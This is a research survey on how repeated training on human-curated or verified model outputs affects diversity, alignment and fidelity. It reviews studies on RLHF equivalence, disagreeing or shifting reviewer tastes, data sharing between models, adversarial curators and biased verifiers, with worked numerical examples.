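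Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to fit language models to people's preferences. People compare outputs, the developers fit a reward to the comparisons, and they then adjust the model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adjusted model and the original, so β sets how strongly the original model holds the new one back. The best possible solution gives each output a probability proportional to

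p_0(x) e^(r(x)/β),

where p_0 is the original model.

When people pick each favourite from a large number of outputs K, each round of curation multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward, in the limit of large K. After t rounds, the probability is proportional to p_0(x) e^(t r(x)), where p_0 is the starting distribution. This is the RLHF solution with a KL penalty of β = 1/t, so ten rounds of curation give the same distribution as one ideal RLHF run with β = 0.1. Ferbach and colleagues call this surprising because the developers train only on the outputs people kept and never see the reward or the rejected outputs.

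With only a few candidates, the match is approximate. In the recipe example, ten rounds of choosing between two candidates gave odds of about 42 to 1, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.19. At any K, the loop also differs from RLHF in an important practical way. A developer using RLHF picks a value of β and stops, whereas the loop's effective β keeps falling as long as the rounds continue, even if no one decides to weaken the penalty.

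Because of this link, evidence about RLHF is also relevant, and it points to less variety. Ferbach and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues in which a single RLHF stage made a language model's outputs less diverse than they had been after ordinary fine-tuning. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) summarises several later studies in which training after the initial stage improved the main score but reduced diversity, whether measured by meaning or by wording.

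*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces the lost diversity to the penalty itself. Suppose that the original model produces bread and soup equally often and that people choose bread over soup 60% of the time, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. The formula implies that with β = 1, the adjusted model also produces bread 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and it produces bread 98% of the time. The penalty holds the model close to the original, but at low values of β it still lets a modest majority preference become near-unanimity. The paper's proposed remedy is to split the penalty into two parts, so that developers can control diversity separately from closeness to the original model.

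### What happened to the images

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, such as cats and ships. They trained an image generator on the 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, and the researchers used the choice rule to select 2,500 for further training. The reward came from a separate classifier rather than people. This classifier labels 92.39% of the real test images correctly.

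In the first run, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane. The average reward rose steadily, and within ten rounds the output had collapsed to airplanes. This preference was very strong, since an image with probability 1 was e^5 (about 148) times as likely to be selected as one with probability 0. The run confirms the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to how fast ordinary human tastes would produce it.

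The second run is more informative about human review because its reward did not favour any particular class. Ferbach and colleagues set the reward at 15 times the classifier's confidence in its best guess, which is a bit like asking reviewers to keep the clearest pictures. Over 20 rounds, average confidence rose as intended, but the classes became more and more unequal in size because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Three independent runs gave similar results. Reviewers who keep only clear pictures could unbalance a collection in the same way, even if they have no preference between cats and ships.

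Quality improved while coverage fell. In their appendix, Ferbach and colleagues report that precision rose in both runs, so anyone inspecting the images one at a time would have seen an improvement. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the generated collection as a whole is from the real one, also rose sharply. A higher FID can mean worse images, but they attribute most of the increase to unequal class proportions. In the airplane run, FID levelled off when the share of airplanes peaked.

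Later experiments reproduced the concentration. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), the generator also produced more and more airplanes when the curators were honest, and the average reward rose steadily. Falahati and colleagues ran the same loop for 25 rounds and measured the entropy of the classes, which is about 2.3 when all ten are equally common and zero when only one remains. With a single preferred class, entropy ended at 0.032, so more than 99% of the images were in one class. The images within a class also became much more alike. Their variance was 0.05, compared with 0.85 when the researchers rotated among five preferred classes. The theory predicts this, because the reward also differs among airplanes and is highest for those the classifier identifies most confidently.

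Falahati and colleagues also replaced the classifier with three programs that score images for human appeal: PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. This is closer to the Midjourney case, and the results were less extreme. When one program chose all the images, FID worsened to between 60 and 72, compared with 100 for the single-class reward, but the variety of the images still collapsed. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels across, so it is unclear how well these scores reflect what people would choose.

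### Language models

Falahati and colleagues ran the closest test on text in another experiment, using Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 responses to prompts from an existing collection. The researchers used a scoring program to choose among the responses by the same rule, then trained the model on the chosen ones. The program scored helpfulness in one version, safety in another, and alternated between the two in a third.

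Choosing for one quality improved that quality but damaged the other, and it left the writing more repetitive. Distinct two-word sequences made up between 0.47 and 0.49 of all two-word sequences with a single reward, against about 0.60 when the rewards alternated. The growth in perplexity on text the model had not trained on was roughly 8 to 9 with a single reward and about 6 with both. Since all three versions involved curation, the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from curation and how much would have occurred without it. The results suggest that the choice of reward matters even when the rest of the loop stays the same.

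Other language-model experiments use looser versions of the loop. *DIVE* (2025) compared ordinary iterative self-improvement, in which a model trains on its own selected outputs, with a version designed to preserve variety. The second version was more diverse on six measures after every iteration, and the gap widened with further iterations. This fits the theory's prediction that losses of diversity compound, but it could also mean that the second version kept gaining diversity.

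*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) examines models that train on their own correct answers to programming problems. It starts from the idea that ordinary sampling reinforces the strategies a model already prefers. On hard problems, models trained on deliberately varied solutions were more than three times as likely as the original model to solve a new problem in at least one of eight attempts. Training on ordinary correct samples brought little improvement, even with 16 times as many of them. Varied but incorrect solutions also made better training data than ordinary correct ones. In this case, the range of solutions in the training set mattered more than their quality. However, the filter tested for correctness rather than preference, so this isn't direct evidence about what happens when people keep their favourites.

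### How realistic the assumptions are

The theory assumes that each new model learns the kept data perfectly, with unlimited capacity and unlimited samples. In practice, samples are limited, so the proportions of outputs tied for the highest reward drift at random instead of staying fixed, and some of these outputs disappear, just as they would without curation. But real models also generalise, so they can produce outputs that were in neither the training data nor the initial model's usual range. Later models may therefore exceed the highest reward available at the start.

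Developers also often continue training an existing model instead of starting again. Ferbach and colleagues did this in their CIFAR-10 runs because each retraining from scratch took about 20 hours. They note that starting each model near a good solution makes stability easier to achieve, but the classes still became unbalanced.

A bigger difference between the theory and Midjourney is that the theory leaves out users' requests. It assumes that all outputs compete in a single pool, whereas a Midjourney picture of a lighthouse competes only with the three other pictures made for the same request. If people keep asking for different things, and developers train the next model on the requests as well as the pictures, then the theory applies to each request separately. Pictures of lighthouses would come to look more alike, but they wouldn't displace pictures of bathrooms.

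The variety of people's requests is a substantial point in favour of human involvement. JourneyDB contains about 1.7 million distinct requests, and Sun and colleagues found a long tail of uncommon styles among them. But that variety didn't come from people choosing among four pictures, and it doesn't preserve variety among the outputs for a single request. In the Qwen experiment, the prompts came from outside the loop in every round, yet single-reward curation still produced more repetitive text than the alternating version.

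The theory also assumes that everyone shares one fixed reward, but people disagree, and their tastes shift as they see more generated content. Falahati and colleagues prove that alternating between two sufficiently different rewards can preserve outputs that satisfy each of them. Wei and colleagues find that tastes that follow the model can lock in whatever had an early advantage. In the original model, an output's reward doesn't depend on how common it is, so the model leaves out a user who tires of bread because there is so much of it.

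The results above concern training on generated data alone. Web datasets will presumably still contain human work, and when Ferbach and colleagues added real images in every round, the classes stayed roughly balanced.

### When concentration is the goal

Arguably, none of this is a failure. Ferbach and colleagues describe the loop as optimising human preferences, and developers spend heavily on RLHF to achieve much the same thing. If users' everyday choices achieve it for free, later models will produce more of what people want. For some tasks, convergence on one output is right. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water doesn't need varied answers, and a company that generates pictures for its catalogue may want them all in the same style. The rise in precision in the CIFAR-10 runs helps anyone who needs a single convincing picture.

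Repeatedly keeping preferred outputs moves the data away from the real distribution until only the favourites are left. A defender of curation can't call this success and also claim that the process keeps the data realistic. Whether the result is acceptable depends on what the data are for. Training a photo-sorting program on users' favourite pictures, for example, would be a mistake if the program must also handle the dull and badly lit photographs that people take.

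Concentrating on the outputs people prefer can leave them dissatisfied, even when pleasing them is the only aim. In this model, each output has its own reward, and people express their preferences by picking one candidate at a time. A user who wants ten different dinner ideas may prefer bread to soup in every comparison and still be unhappy with ten bread recipes.

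## Reviewers who disagree, tastes that shift and models that share data

The theory that repeated choices leave only the favourites assumes that everyone has the same fixed taste and that each model trains only on its own outputs. In practice, reviewers disagree, their tastes change, and developers train models on one another's data. Whether outputs still narrow under these conditions depends partly on what one measures. Alignment is how much reviewers like a model's outputs, usually measured as an average reward. Fidelity is how closely the distribution of outputs matches that of real data. A change to the process can improve one and damage the other.

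### Two groups with different favourites

Falahati and colleagues model disagreement with two rewards, r_1 and r_2. Each choice uses r_1 with probability q and r_2 with probability 1 − q. Here q could be the share of choices that one group of users makes, or a developer's decision about how much weight to give one goal. When people choose from a large number of candidates, the next model's distribution is

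p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) [q e^r_1(x)/Z_1 + (1 − q) e^r_2(x)/Z_2],

where Z_1 and Z_2 are the averages of e^r_1 and e^r_2 over the current model's outputs.

These averages protect both groups' favourites. If soups become rare, the average appeal of the outputs to soup lovers falls, so each remaining soup gets a larger share of their choices. Under certain conditions, the model therefore settles on a mixture of each group's favourite outputs.

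The exact mixture depends on leakage, which is the extent to which one group's choices also reinforce the other group's favourites. Each group's favoured region contains every output with a reward within ε of that group's maximum. The separation Δ is roughly how far below its own maximum each group rates the other's favourites. The leakage factor is

κ = e^(−(Δ − 2ε)),

which limits how strongly a group's choices can favour an output in the other region relative to one in its own. If Δ is the same for both groups and the first region's share of the outputs settles down, that share must lie between (q − κ)/(1 − κ) and q/(1 − κ).

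With q = 0.5, Δ = 3 and ε = 0.1, κ is e^(−2.8), or about 0.061. The lower limit is 0.439/0.939 and the upper limit is 0.5/0.939, so the first region ends up with between 47% and 53% of the outputs. If Δ is only 1, κ rises to 0.45 and the limits widen to 9% and 91%, too wide to guarantee balance.

Small groups get less of what they like than their share of the choices would suggest. Suppose a model writes only soups and breads, and each group's e^r is 20 times as high for its favourite as for the other kind. Solving the update for a stable mixture gives bread 5.8% of the recipes if bread lovers make 10% of the choices, about 0.3% if they make 5%, and none if they make 2%. The bread lovers' tastes stay the same, but once bread is rare, even they often choose a soup because there are so many more soups to choose from.

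The threshold is much higher when people see only a few candidates. Choosing one of four can at most quadruple a rare kind's share. If bread lovers make 20% of the choices and everyone else avoids bread whenever possible, bread's share falls by about 20% per round once it is rare. With four candidates, a group facing such a united majority must make more than a quarter of the choices to keep its favourite in the data.

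A compromise can also displace both favourites. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and each gives an e^r of 2 to its own favourite and 1 to the other's. Plain soup and plain bread then both average 1.5. If both groups give bread soup 1.6, it gains on the other two in every round and eventually replaces them. Falahati and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that everything outside the two favoured regions loses share in every round. They acknowledge that a compromise that gains share would have to count as a favoured region of its own. In their simulation with points on a plane, two clusters survived when the groups' ideal points were far apart, but merged into one when the distance fell below about 2.

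### What survived in the experiments

Falahati and colleagues tested the theory by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with up to five preferred classes. Each choice used one of these preferences, picked at random with equal probability. The third column below converts the entropy into the number of equally common classes that would produce it.

| Preferred classes | Class entropy after 25 rounds | Equivalent number of equal classes | FID |
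|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 1.098 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 1.357 | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 1.670 | 5.3 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 1.687 | 5.4 | 35.9 |

Using more preferences clearly preserved more variety among the classes and kept the generated data closer to the real data. But even with five preferences, the generated data had only about as much variety as 5.4 equally common classes, while the real data has ten.

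When the groups were unequal, the images were less diverse than the theory predicts. The run that used the less common preference for 30% of choices had an entropy of 0.036, which means almost all the images were in one class. A 30% to 70% split between the two preferred classes would have given an entropy of about 0.61. The runs at 10% and 20% also nearly collapsed, while the run at 40% did not. Too few candidates per choice or imperfect training could explain this.

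The results were similar when programs that score human appeal replaced the classifier. FID was at least 60 with one program, between 52 and 58 with two, and about 44 with all three. PickScore and ImageReward differed enough to preserve some variety when used without the aesthetic predictor, but variation in the aesthetic score, which neither selected for, fell to about the level seen with a single program.

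In text, the effect was clearest when the preferences were simple. Falahati and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 rounds while alternating between two target lengths. The lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart. In their Qwen-2.5-1.5B experiment, alternating between helpfulness and safety kept both scores competitive. Perplexity still rose, though less than with a single reward, so disagreement slowed the deterioration but did not stop it.

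### Content that nobody likes best

The proof that both groups' favourites survive also implies that everything else disappears. Falahati and colleagues assume that all content outside the favoured regions loses share, and from this they show that its total share shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round. A single reward also causes this kind of geometric decay.

Content doesn't have to be unpopular to disappear this way. Suppose a model starts with 45% soups, 45% breads and 10% pickles. Half of the choices come from soup lovers, who give soups an e^r of 2 and everything else 1, and the other half come from bread lovers, who do the same for bread. Each group likes pickles exactly as much as the other group's favourite. After one round of choosing from many candidates, pickles fall to 6.9%, and after ten rounds to 0.2%, while soups and breads have just under 50% each.

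The favourites may also end up in the wrong proportions. With little leakage, each region's share approaches the share of choices made with its reward, regardless of how common the content is in the real data. If 90% of real recipes are soups and 9% are breads, two equally large groups of reviewers, one strongly preferring soups and the other breads, will still push the model towards half of each. Falahati and colleagues show that, in an idealised case, the outcome is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of dividing gains between parties. It may be fair to both groups, but it doesn't depend on the real frequencies.

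A real crowd has far more than two tastes, and the theory extends to any finite number of rewards. With enough different reviewers, the favoured regions might cover most of the real data, which is a good reason to recruit a varied group. But that would require nearly every kind of content to be somebody's favourite, and a lot of useful text is not. Few people would choose a parking regulation, a list of spare parts or an apology for a late delivery over the alternatives. Even if the crowd did favour every kind of content, it would have to favour each in the right proportion to reproduce the real distribution.

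### Tastes that follow the model

What models show people may also change their preferences. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions. In their theoretical model, the reward for each output is a weighted sum of its features, such as tone or topic, and the weights represent reviewers' preferences. After each round, the weights move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs, so people come to like what they see most often.

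This can turn an accidental lead into a preference. For example, a model might write 60% soups and 40% breads for reviewers who initially have no preference. Their first choices are random, but they see more soups than breads and begin to like soups slightly more. If their tastes move a tenth of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, and they choose from many candidates, soups rise to about 80% after ten rounds and 99.7% after 20. These figures assume τ = 1, where τ sets how consistently people choose the higher reward. If the model had started with 60% breads, breads would have taken over instead.

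At the end of this process, alignment looks excellent because people like soup and the model gives them soup, but fidelity is terrible. The reviewers started with no preference, so they didn't steer the model towards what they had wanted all along. If people tired of common outputs instead, their changing tastes might protect variety, but the basic model doesn't include that possibility.

Wei and colleagues prove that, without real data, any single output can be a permanent end point, where the model produces nothing else and tastes have fully adapted to it. Even when outputs have completely unrelated features, their proof that the process reaches such a point requires one output to start with more than 87.5% of the total and tastes to be close to it already. The proof therefore doesn't show that every small lead grows to dominance, although the calculation above shows that one can.

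Their CIFAR-10 runs started from a much more even distribution. When the initial taste favoured airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When it favoured cats, cats became dominant instead. But tastes started out favouring the winning class and moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, so a fixed preference would probably have produced much the same result. The runs show that the initial preference matters, but they provide little evidence of how much changing tastes add.

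The outcome can stop depending on the starting point if developers mix in a fixed distribution of reference data, meaning real data, in every round. Let η be the share of synthetic data in each training set. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and people's tastes converge to a single stable outcome from any starting point if

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ). These constants limit how much one round of curation can magnify a difference in the model's distribution or in people's tastes. If the reference data dilute both effects enough, any two starting points move closer together in every round.

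With τ = 1, the condition requires synthetic data to make up less than 0.3% of the training set. With τ = 5, the value used in the experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion. But Wei and colleagues note that the constants describe the worst case, and the experiments suggest that much less real data can be enough. With 10% synthetic data, the classes stayed close to equal for 20 rounds, whether the initial taste favoured airplanes or cats.

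Even when retraining converges to the same outcome from any starting point, reviewers' preferences can shift that outcome away from the reference data. Suppose the reference data are half soup and half bread, and reviewers' e^r is fixed at twice as high for bread as for soup. If half the training data is synthetic, the formula that Wei and colleagues derive for a large number of candidates gives a stable share of 64% bread. If 10% is synthetic, the share is 52%.

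Developers can also choose reference data that are deliberately unrepresentative. Wei and colleagues looked for the cheapest mixture that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output, assuming that these images cost more to collect. With 67% synthetic data, each of the four classes made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the output. The collection cost was about a third lower than with 80% ordinary CIFAR-10 data, which also met the target. But the method protects only the classes that someone lists, and it can do so at the expense of others. The optimised reference data are about 97% images from the four protected classes, and the rest come from the cheapest classes, so there are no birds, cats, deer or dogs.

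### When more curation makes things worse

Reviewers who curate data for one model can also affect other models, because developers collect training data from shared sources. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on real data, their own outputs and each other's. They show that curating more of the data for one model can reduce its own alignment, the other model's, or both.

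The most obvious cause is conflicting tastes. If much of a model's curated data comes from another model whose users want something different, adding more of it pulls the model away from what its own users prefer. A less obvious cause is feedback, which can reverse the effect even when the curated data initially moves the model toward those preferences.

For example, suppose the reviewers of model A want spicy recipes, and the spicy ones they choose also tend to be long. Model B trains on these recipes, but its reviewers like length and dislike spice. The longer A's recipes become, the more long, mild recipes B contributes to A's training data. In this example, extra curation by A's reviewers directly adds one unit of spice and one unit of length to A's recipes. Through B's data, each unit of added length then adds another half unit of length and removes 0.8 units of spice. Length settles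 two units above its old level, because 2 = 1 + 0.5 × 2. Spice settles 0.6 units below its old level, because 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so A's recipes become milder even though its reviewers chose a larger number of spicy ones.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. The long-run change in alignment is proportional to g · Sa, where a is the direction in which the curated data push the model, g is the direction that would improve alignment fastest, and S is a matrix that accounts for the feedback. In the recipe example, g · a is 1 but g · Sa is −0.6, so a push toward better alignment ends up reducing it. Zhang and colleagues' numerical example has the same reversal, but its feedback is so strong that repeated training would move away from the stable point. A larger simulation is more convincing because it does settle. Extra curation of the first model improved the alignment of both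 models when the link between them was weak. When the link was strong, it still helped the first model but harmed the second.

They also tested the idea with two image generators and a reward for colour. One generator's curator preferred warm colours, such as red and orange, and the other's preferred cool blues. Each generator trained on 8,000 images per round, half real and half curated, for 54 rounds. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 2,000 extra curated images per round for the warm generator, which raised its curated share to 60%. They compared six settings that differed in how much synthetic data each generator took from the other.

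When no more than 30% of the warm generator's synthetic data came from the cool one, the extra curation made the warm generator's images warmer, as intended. In one setting with a larger share, the extra curation lowered the warm generator's reward and raised the cool generator's. The extra images also reduced the share of real images in the warm generator's data from 50% to 40%, so curation wasn't the only thing that changed. Still, the opposite results in different settings suggest that sharing data mattered.

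Where curation succeeded, the images were not realistic. The reward favoured pictures dominated by one colour, and a growing number became blurry, almost uniform patches whose original subject was no longer recognisable. When each generator took 70% to 80% of its synthetic data from the other, neither satisfied its curator, but the colours were closer to those of real photographs than in the settings where curation succeeded.

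Alignment scores can also fail to reflect changes in a model. Zhang and colleagues trained one small language model to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, each using only curated data from the other. Each model's score hardly changed on its own task but rose on the kind of text the other model handled. A developer who tracked only the original task would have concluded that sharing data had little effect.

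In a study of networks of models without human curation, Wei and colleagues show that sharing data reduces the variety across models. Different companies' data and users might otherwise preserve this variety even if each model became narrower. Suppose four models share synthetic data equally, and each trains on equal amounts of real and synthetic data. If they reproduce their training data perfectly, the variance between their average outputs can be at most a quarter of the variance between their real datasets. In an experiment with four image generators trained on different sets of CIFAR-10 classes, denser sharing generally made their outputs similar faster. Curation would have to overcome this effect to keep the models distinct.

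### Careless and malicious reviewers

Some reviewers choose carelessly, and others may deliberately choose outputs that genuine users dislike, for example to damage a competitor's model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* shows that the outputs' average appeal to genuine users still rises if these reviewers' rewards are positively correlated with genuine users' rewards or unrelated to them. If the correlation is negative, the average appeal may fall.

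Random choices leave the distribution unchanged on average, so they only slow the process down. In the earlier example, one round of choosing from many candidates raised bread from 50% to 66.7%. If half of the reviewers chose at random, bread would rise only to 58.3%. Careless reviewers delay alignment, but when the model starts out realistic, they also delay the loss of fidelity.

Deliberate manipulation does more damage. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in which users preferred some classes to others, changing a carefully chosen 20% of the preference labels made the model produce mostly the classes that users liked least. Random changes to the same number of labels had a weaker and less consistent effect. Mixing real images into the manipulated data moved the class proportions back towards those of the real collection, but the model still did not favour the classes that users preferred.

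## Checking outputs for correctness

The case for curation is strongest when reviewers check dates, sums or program code, because this standard doesn't pull a model towards their own tastes, as keeping their favourites does. A model that trains only on its own outputs learns nothing new about the world. A verifier who knows that a date is wrong, or who can run a program to see whether it works, has information the model lacks, and each decision to accept or reject an output passes on a little of it.

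### Right answers that the model can't pick out

Feng and colleagues were the first to study this argument systematically. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Eigenvalues are characteristic numbers of a matrix that a computer can calculate exactly, so it is clear which answers are right. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true values.

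After training on 200,000 examples, the model answered 20.2% of new problems correctly. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was correct for 60.4% of problems. But when the researchers chose the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability, accuracy was only 19.2%, so the model's probabilities did not help them pick out the correct answers.

The researchers then had the model answer millions of new problems and trained new models on its answers. A model trained on ten million unchecked answers, 50 times the number of original examples, was less accurate than the model that had generated them. When a program compared each answer with the true eigenvalues and kept only the correct ones, accuracy nearly doubled.

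### How reliable a verifier must be

Feng and colleagues derive a measure of verifier quality from a simpler problem in which every item has one of two labels. Suppose that a share p of the generated labels is wrong, and that the verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. The measure is

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

They prove that, with unlimited data, the next model is always right if p is below p* and always wrong if p is above it.

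Wrong labels outnumber correct ones in the kept data once the generator's error rate, p, exceeds the threshold p*. The correct labels that are kept make up (1 − p)φ of everything generated and the wrong ones make up pψ, and these are equal when p = p*. Without a verifier, p* is 0.5, and with a perfect verifier it is 1. A reviewer who keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has a p* of 0.75. If 70% of the generated labels are wrong, 44% of those this reviewer keeps are wrong, but the correct ones are in the majority, so the next model can learn the right rule.

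This is encouraging for human review, since reviewers don't have to be perfect. However, the theory assumes one error rate for all items. If a model mislabels 60% of soups and 80% of pickles, the same reviewer would presumably make the next model better at labeling soups but worse at labeling pickles.

In the eigenvalue task, Feng and colleagues tested verifiers that kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With ten million answers, the new model outperformed its generator once p* passed about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that lets through roughly 54% of the wrong answers. They describe this threshold as close to the generator's error rate, although the generator's 20% accuracy implies an error rate of about 80%. A rather poor verifier therefore did better than the two-label theory would suggest. One possible reason is that wrong eigenvalues differ from one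 another, whereas with two labels each question has only one possible wrong answer.

### Better writers can be worse reviewers

Feng and colleagues also tested news summarisation, a task with no single right answer. They trained Meta's language model Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They scored each generated summary using Rouge-1, which measures how many words it shares with the human one.

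The researchers first scored the generated summaries by comparing them with human summaries. A model trained on the top-scoring eighth did better than a model trained on all the human summaries. They also tried selecting summaries without human ones for comparison, using Llama-3, a newer model that writes better summaries than Llama-2. Keeping the summaries to which Llama-3 assigned the highest probability worked about as well as choosing at random. Using Llama-2 to select from its own summaries in the same way worked better, and the resulting model beat the original.

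Llama-2 was choosing articles as well as summaries, which partly explains the result. Feng and colleagues suggest that it favoured easy-to-learn examples from a larger pool of articles than it had trained on, so the mix of articles changed. An average score can then rise even if articles about complicated events or unusual subjects become rarer in the training data. The experiment did not measure which articles were kept.

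### Repeated rounds converge on the verifier's belief

One round of checking can improve a model, but recursive training involves many. Yi and colleagues study repeated checking in linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from a list of features x by giving each feature a weight. The true weights are θ*. The verifier has its own belief about them, θ_c, and accepts an example if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

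Here ‖x‖ is the size of the feature list, r sets how far from its belief the verifier will accept a value, and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. The verifier only answers yes or no and may not be able to state θ_c, just as a cook can tell that a baking time is wrong without knowing the average. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*.

Yi and colleagues split the new model's error after one round into three parts:

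- Synthetic variance is the random error that comes from generating a limited number of examples. It shrinks as the number of accepted examples grows.
- Verification variance is what remains of the random error in the original model, which learned from a limited amount of real data. Checking reduces it.
- Verification bias is the systematic error that the verifier's mistaken belief introduces.

A round of checking helps when it removes more of the original random error than the other two parts add.

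Their simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose loaves bake for 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, but the few real recipes available happen to average 27. The model generates many baking times around 27, a reviewer accepts those within some range, and the average of the accepted times becomes the model's new average. The table shows the results for three reviewers whose ranges all include the true average of 30.

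| Reviewer accepts | Bias | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–37 minutes | None | 27 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 30 |
| 25–39 minutes | Mild | 27 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 32 |
| 29–43 minutes | Strong | 27 | 32.3 | 34.2 | 35.1 | 36 |

The unbiased reviewer roughly halves the error in each round. With the mildly biased reviewer, the first round removes most of the error, but later rounds push the average past 30 minutes to 32. With the strongly biased reviewer, the average ends up off by six minutes, twice the original error.

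Yi and colleagues prove that if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, repeated rounds bring the model to the verifier's belief from any starting point, and the influence of the original real data fades. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends up. They consider a mildly biased verifier the most relevant case in practice, because a perfectly unbiased one is unrealistic. A developer who sees good results after one or two rounds therefore can't assume that more rounds will help.

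The proof requires the verifier to reject errors in both directions. In the theory, if a reviewer rejects only baking times above 39 minutes, the average keeps drifting down without limit. Reviewers who look for only one kind of fault, such as excessive length, could cause a similar drift.

The theory leaves out an important part of coverage because the model generates every batch with the same standard deviation of 5 minutes, which restores the unusual baking times that the reviewer has just rejected. A real generative model would also learn the spread from the accepted data. With the mildly biased reviewer, the standard deviation of the accepted times is only about 3.2 minutes after the first round, and loaves that take more than 39 minutes are gone from the training data. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis reduces quality and diversity to a single measure of distance from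 the truth.

### Forty rounds of handwritten digits

Their main experiment started with a generator of handwritten digits trained on only 500 real images. The verifier was a program trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, the researchers kept the 10% of images the verifier rated most likely to be real and retrained the generator on them.

FID measures the difference between generated and real images, and is zero when their features have the same averages and spread. After 40 rounds, the best generator had an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without a verifier severely degraded the images.

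This is an impressive recovery from 500 images, but a verifier can improve a model only if it has information that the model lacks, and here that information came from real data. The best verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer images brought smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or a decline. When the generator also started with all 60,000 images, checking prevented collapse but didn't improve FID.

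The researchers also balanced the ten digits. They used a generator that can draw a specified digit, and they kept the top 10% for each digit separately because otherwise "easily generated digits would dominate the retained synthetic data". The balance between ones and eights therefore came from a quota, not from the verifier's judgement of individual images.

There was no such quota for different ways of writing the same digit. Yi and colleagues attribute the eventual plateau partly to the limited variety in the first 500 images, and partly to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected kinds of image that were harder to generate. For example, if the generator draws eights with an unusual loop badly, few of them will reach the top 10%, even though an eight written that way may be valid.

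A second measure suggests that this had a downside. Like perplexity, the negative evidence lower bound (negative ELBO) rises when a model gives a low probability to real data. In a 50-round version of the experiment, it improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, even as FID kept improving. It ended at about 111, compared with 92 for a generator trained on all the real images. The digits looked sharper, but the model fit real handwriting less well. A loss of variety would produce this pattern, but the measure doesn't distinguish it from other problems.

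Yi and colleagues also retrained a version of SmolLM2 on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. In each round, they kept the one-eighth of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. The model's score rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without this filtering, the score stayed near its starting point. The experiment shows that a verifier can improve a model, but it provides little evidence about whether one can prevent collapse, because the score didn't fall without one.

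All these experiments used programs instead of human reviewers. One program calculated the right answers, others compared outputs with human summaries, and another was trained on thousands of real images. A person checking a generated essay has no answer key and knows only part of the real data.

### Which questions survive a correctness check

The theory of Yi and colleagues has a safeguard similar to the quota for digits. After checking, it keeps the same number of examples for each independent direction in the data, a bit like keeping equal numbers of questions on politics, sport and mathematics. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) removes this safeguard. Its questions come at random from the real distribution, and its verifier has the exact true answer to each one and accepts any answer within a chosen margin of it. Even with this verifier,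 the accepted data can over-represent questions that the model already answers well.

Suppose a model gives baking times for 1,000 loaves and 1,000 fruit cakes. It is right about loaves but off by an hour on fruit cakes, and it always gives the same answers. A verifier who accepts times within 5 minutes of the truth keeps all 1,000 loaves and no fruit cakes. Every accepted answer is correct, but the next model trains on no fruit cakes, so it learns nothing about the first model's mistake.

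Now suppose the model's answers vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. The verifier accepts about 66 loaves and 40 fruit cakes. The accepted cakes have the right baking times, so the next model can correct the error, even though the verifier has rejected about 95% of the answers. Random variation helps here because it occasionally produces a right answer to a question the model usually gets wrong.

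Sheen and Zhou prove a general version of this for linear regression. The error inherited from the original model stays roughly the same size if the model's answers vary by less than the accepted margin and that margin is smaller than the model's typical error. The inherited error can fall sharply if the answers vary at least as much as the typical error, the margin is much smaller, the verifier accepts enough examples, and the developer retrains the whole model. Retraining only part of the model leaves errors in the rest, which limits the improvement.

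A stricter check isn't always better, because it leaves fewer examples to train on. Sheen and Zhou tested this on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from zero to five. They added random noise to a simple model's predicted ratings, kept those within a set distance of the human rating, and retrained the model. Test error was lowest at an intermediate distance. When they fixed the number of accepted examples at 3,048, a strict check with a moderate amount of noise worked best. This suggests much of the harm from strictness came from having less data.

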